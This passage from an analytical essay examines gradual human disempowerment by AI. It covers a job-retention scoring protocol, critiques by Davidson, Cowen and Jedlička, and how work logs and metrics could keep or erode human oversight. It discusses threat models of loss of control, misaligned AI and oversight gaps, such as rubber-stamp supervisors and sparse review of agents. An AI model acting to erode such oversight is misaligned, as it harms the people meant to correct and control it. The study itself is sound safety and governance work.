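Codifiability is how much of the job the company can write down, irreversibility is how hard the knowledge would be to recover, and criticality is how much the job matters. All three run from 0 to 1. A senior code reviewer with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.32 + 0.24 + 0.27 = 0.83, so the company should keep the reviewer. Suppose that after a year of detailed traces, managers decide they can write down much more of the job and raise codifiability to 0.7. The total drops to 0.63, and the role passes that gate.

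This invented example shows how work records can weaken the protocol's protection. The lower score is correct if the traces preserve the reviewer's judgement. But they may preserve only what the reviewer typed, and the company may not discover this until the reviewer has left.

The protocol also covers whole processes, because a series of sensible decisions can result in nobody knowing how a process works. It issues a warning when AI fully automates at least 80% of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a human somewhere in it. Work that AI does under human supervision doesn't count towards the 80%, so a company could avoid the warning by assigning supervisors who approve everything.

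Experts at the lab set the weights for financial services, and the paper applies them to simplified job profiles. It doesn't test whether companies that follow the protocol do better. The protocol's advantage is that it makes managers record a reason for keeping people that an ordinary calculation of savings would leave out.

Sahoo wants to protect human deliberation even where it is slower and no more accurate, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. Governments would reserve some important decisions for people and give long-term institutions budgets that couldn't be diverted in a crisis. A company could have staff decide a fixed share of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. Sahoo accepts that such rules waste resources. This is a bigger problem for a company than for a government because its competitors may not follow the same rule, so the rule might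 last only if a regulator or industry agreement applied it to all of them.

### Would employers still need to monitor anyone?

An employer monitors workers because it needs their effort. On this view, heavy monitoring is a sign that people still matter, and full automation would end it because the company would no longer employ the engineers whose retries it had counted. The labour process tradition would also lose much of its subject, since employers would have no working time to turn into work.

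This is a good objection to the idea that metrics lead to permanent surveillance of workers, but it weakens the disempowerment argument less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are protected because institutions need them, so the end of monitoring could mean that the company no longer needed its workers and they had lost that protection. The records would have helped the company reach that point. Monitoring might also last longest for overseers, who would be among the last people the company paid for their attention.

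### Loss of control, or control by fewer people?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the most convincing scenarios in the gradual disempowerment paper either need misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to their owners. Even if they did, companies could copy them cheaply enough to drive those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. The few people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers warning them that they were losing control, and Davidson doesn't see why they would fail to agree on a way to stop it.

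In notes described as very rough, Davidson guesses that well-aligned AI leaving every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Labour process theory also fits concentration of power better, because it treats control at work as employers' control over workers.

One reply is that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over how much it collects or where the money goes. Likewise, people could own companies whose AI systems made decisions the owners couldn't follow. But the comparison is a weak guide to gradual loss of control, because British kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, which were obvious at the time.

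Davidson also builds a stronger version of the paper's argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and those that hand over more to imperfect AI gain an advantage over those that hold back. Their staff and customers adopt beliefs that justify this, and many people choose AI systems that play down the warnings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a related route, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less well.

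In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen disputes that humans were ever in control. He expects many competing AI systems with human owners to keep each other in check. For example, AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude against people. But Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion. If a thousand rival companies each cut human review because the others have done so, people lose influence over all of them.

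Davidson also points out that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is well aligned. A worker with an incompetent or biased manager might agree. The harm would come if the system turned out to be worse than it looked and people couldn't take the decisions back.

### Resistance and oversight

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the 2025 paper for modelling almost entirely the forces that speed up disempowerment. People also strike, vote and break machines, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812. Hollywood writers have already used a strike to demand rules on AI, and Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. Countries will also respond differently. Meta's recording programme is a small example, since European law kept the company's employees in Europe out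 of the programme.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and protests, but they expect both to become less effective once employers can use AI workers and governments can use AI to predict unrest. If they are right, resistance works best while institutions still need people. Meta let employees pause its recordings after many protested, but employees it could replace would have had less influence.

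Work records can also strengthen people's position. Without them, nobody can find out what an AI agent did or who approved it. Mary Gray, writing for the Aspen Institute, calls workplace productivity data "the most valuable bargaining chip workers could grab hold of". Kulveit and colleagues themselves want to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, which would require such records.

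An investigator can use a complete log without reading all of it, by taking a sample or by starting from a failure and working backwards. The log can therefore be useful even if, as the usual objection goes, AI will do too much, too fast, for people to oversee. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people already review only a tiny share of what internal agents do. The log helps people keep control if someone outside the system has the time and skill to understand it and the authority to stop what they find. A company that uses the log mainly to cut reviewers' hours leaves fewer people who could do that.

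### What would tell the two accounts apart

Lower wages, weaker unions and less discretion for ordinary staff would be consistent with power moving either to a few people or away from people altogether, so they can't distinguish between the two. What happens at the top of companies is more informative.

| Situation | If power is concentrating in a few people | If people in general are losing control |
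|---|---|---|
| Senior managers think a metric is wrong | They change it and keep their jobs | They leave it alone, or change it and lose business or their posts |
| Owners want the company to pursue a different goal | The agents' work changes | The stated goal changes, but most of the work doesn't |
| The company wants to replace its AI system | It can switch without endangering the business | Nobody understands the operation well enough to switch |
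| The company makes more money | Identifiable people decide how to use it | Automated systems reinvest most of it, and the owners can't redirect them |

The law already requires some company leaders to be human, such as the directors of companies registered in Delaware. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. Such rules make it clear whom to hold responsible, but a human director who can't evaluate an AI's plans would still satisfy the Delaware rule.

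To tell whether executives are losing power to a metric, companies would have to record how often they disagree with it as well as how often they overrule it, because executives might also rarely overrule a metric that is good. Suppose they disagree with it 20 times in one year and overrule it 15 times. If, five years later, they still disagree 20 times but overrule it only three times, they have probably lost some of their power. If they instead disagree three times and overrule it every time, it seems that the metric has improved and they are still in charge of it.

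They may also have stopped disagreeing because they can no longer tell when the metric is wrong. An outside auditor could check this by occasionally planting a flawed recommendation, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest for decisions reserved for humans.
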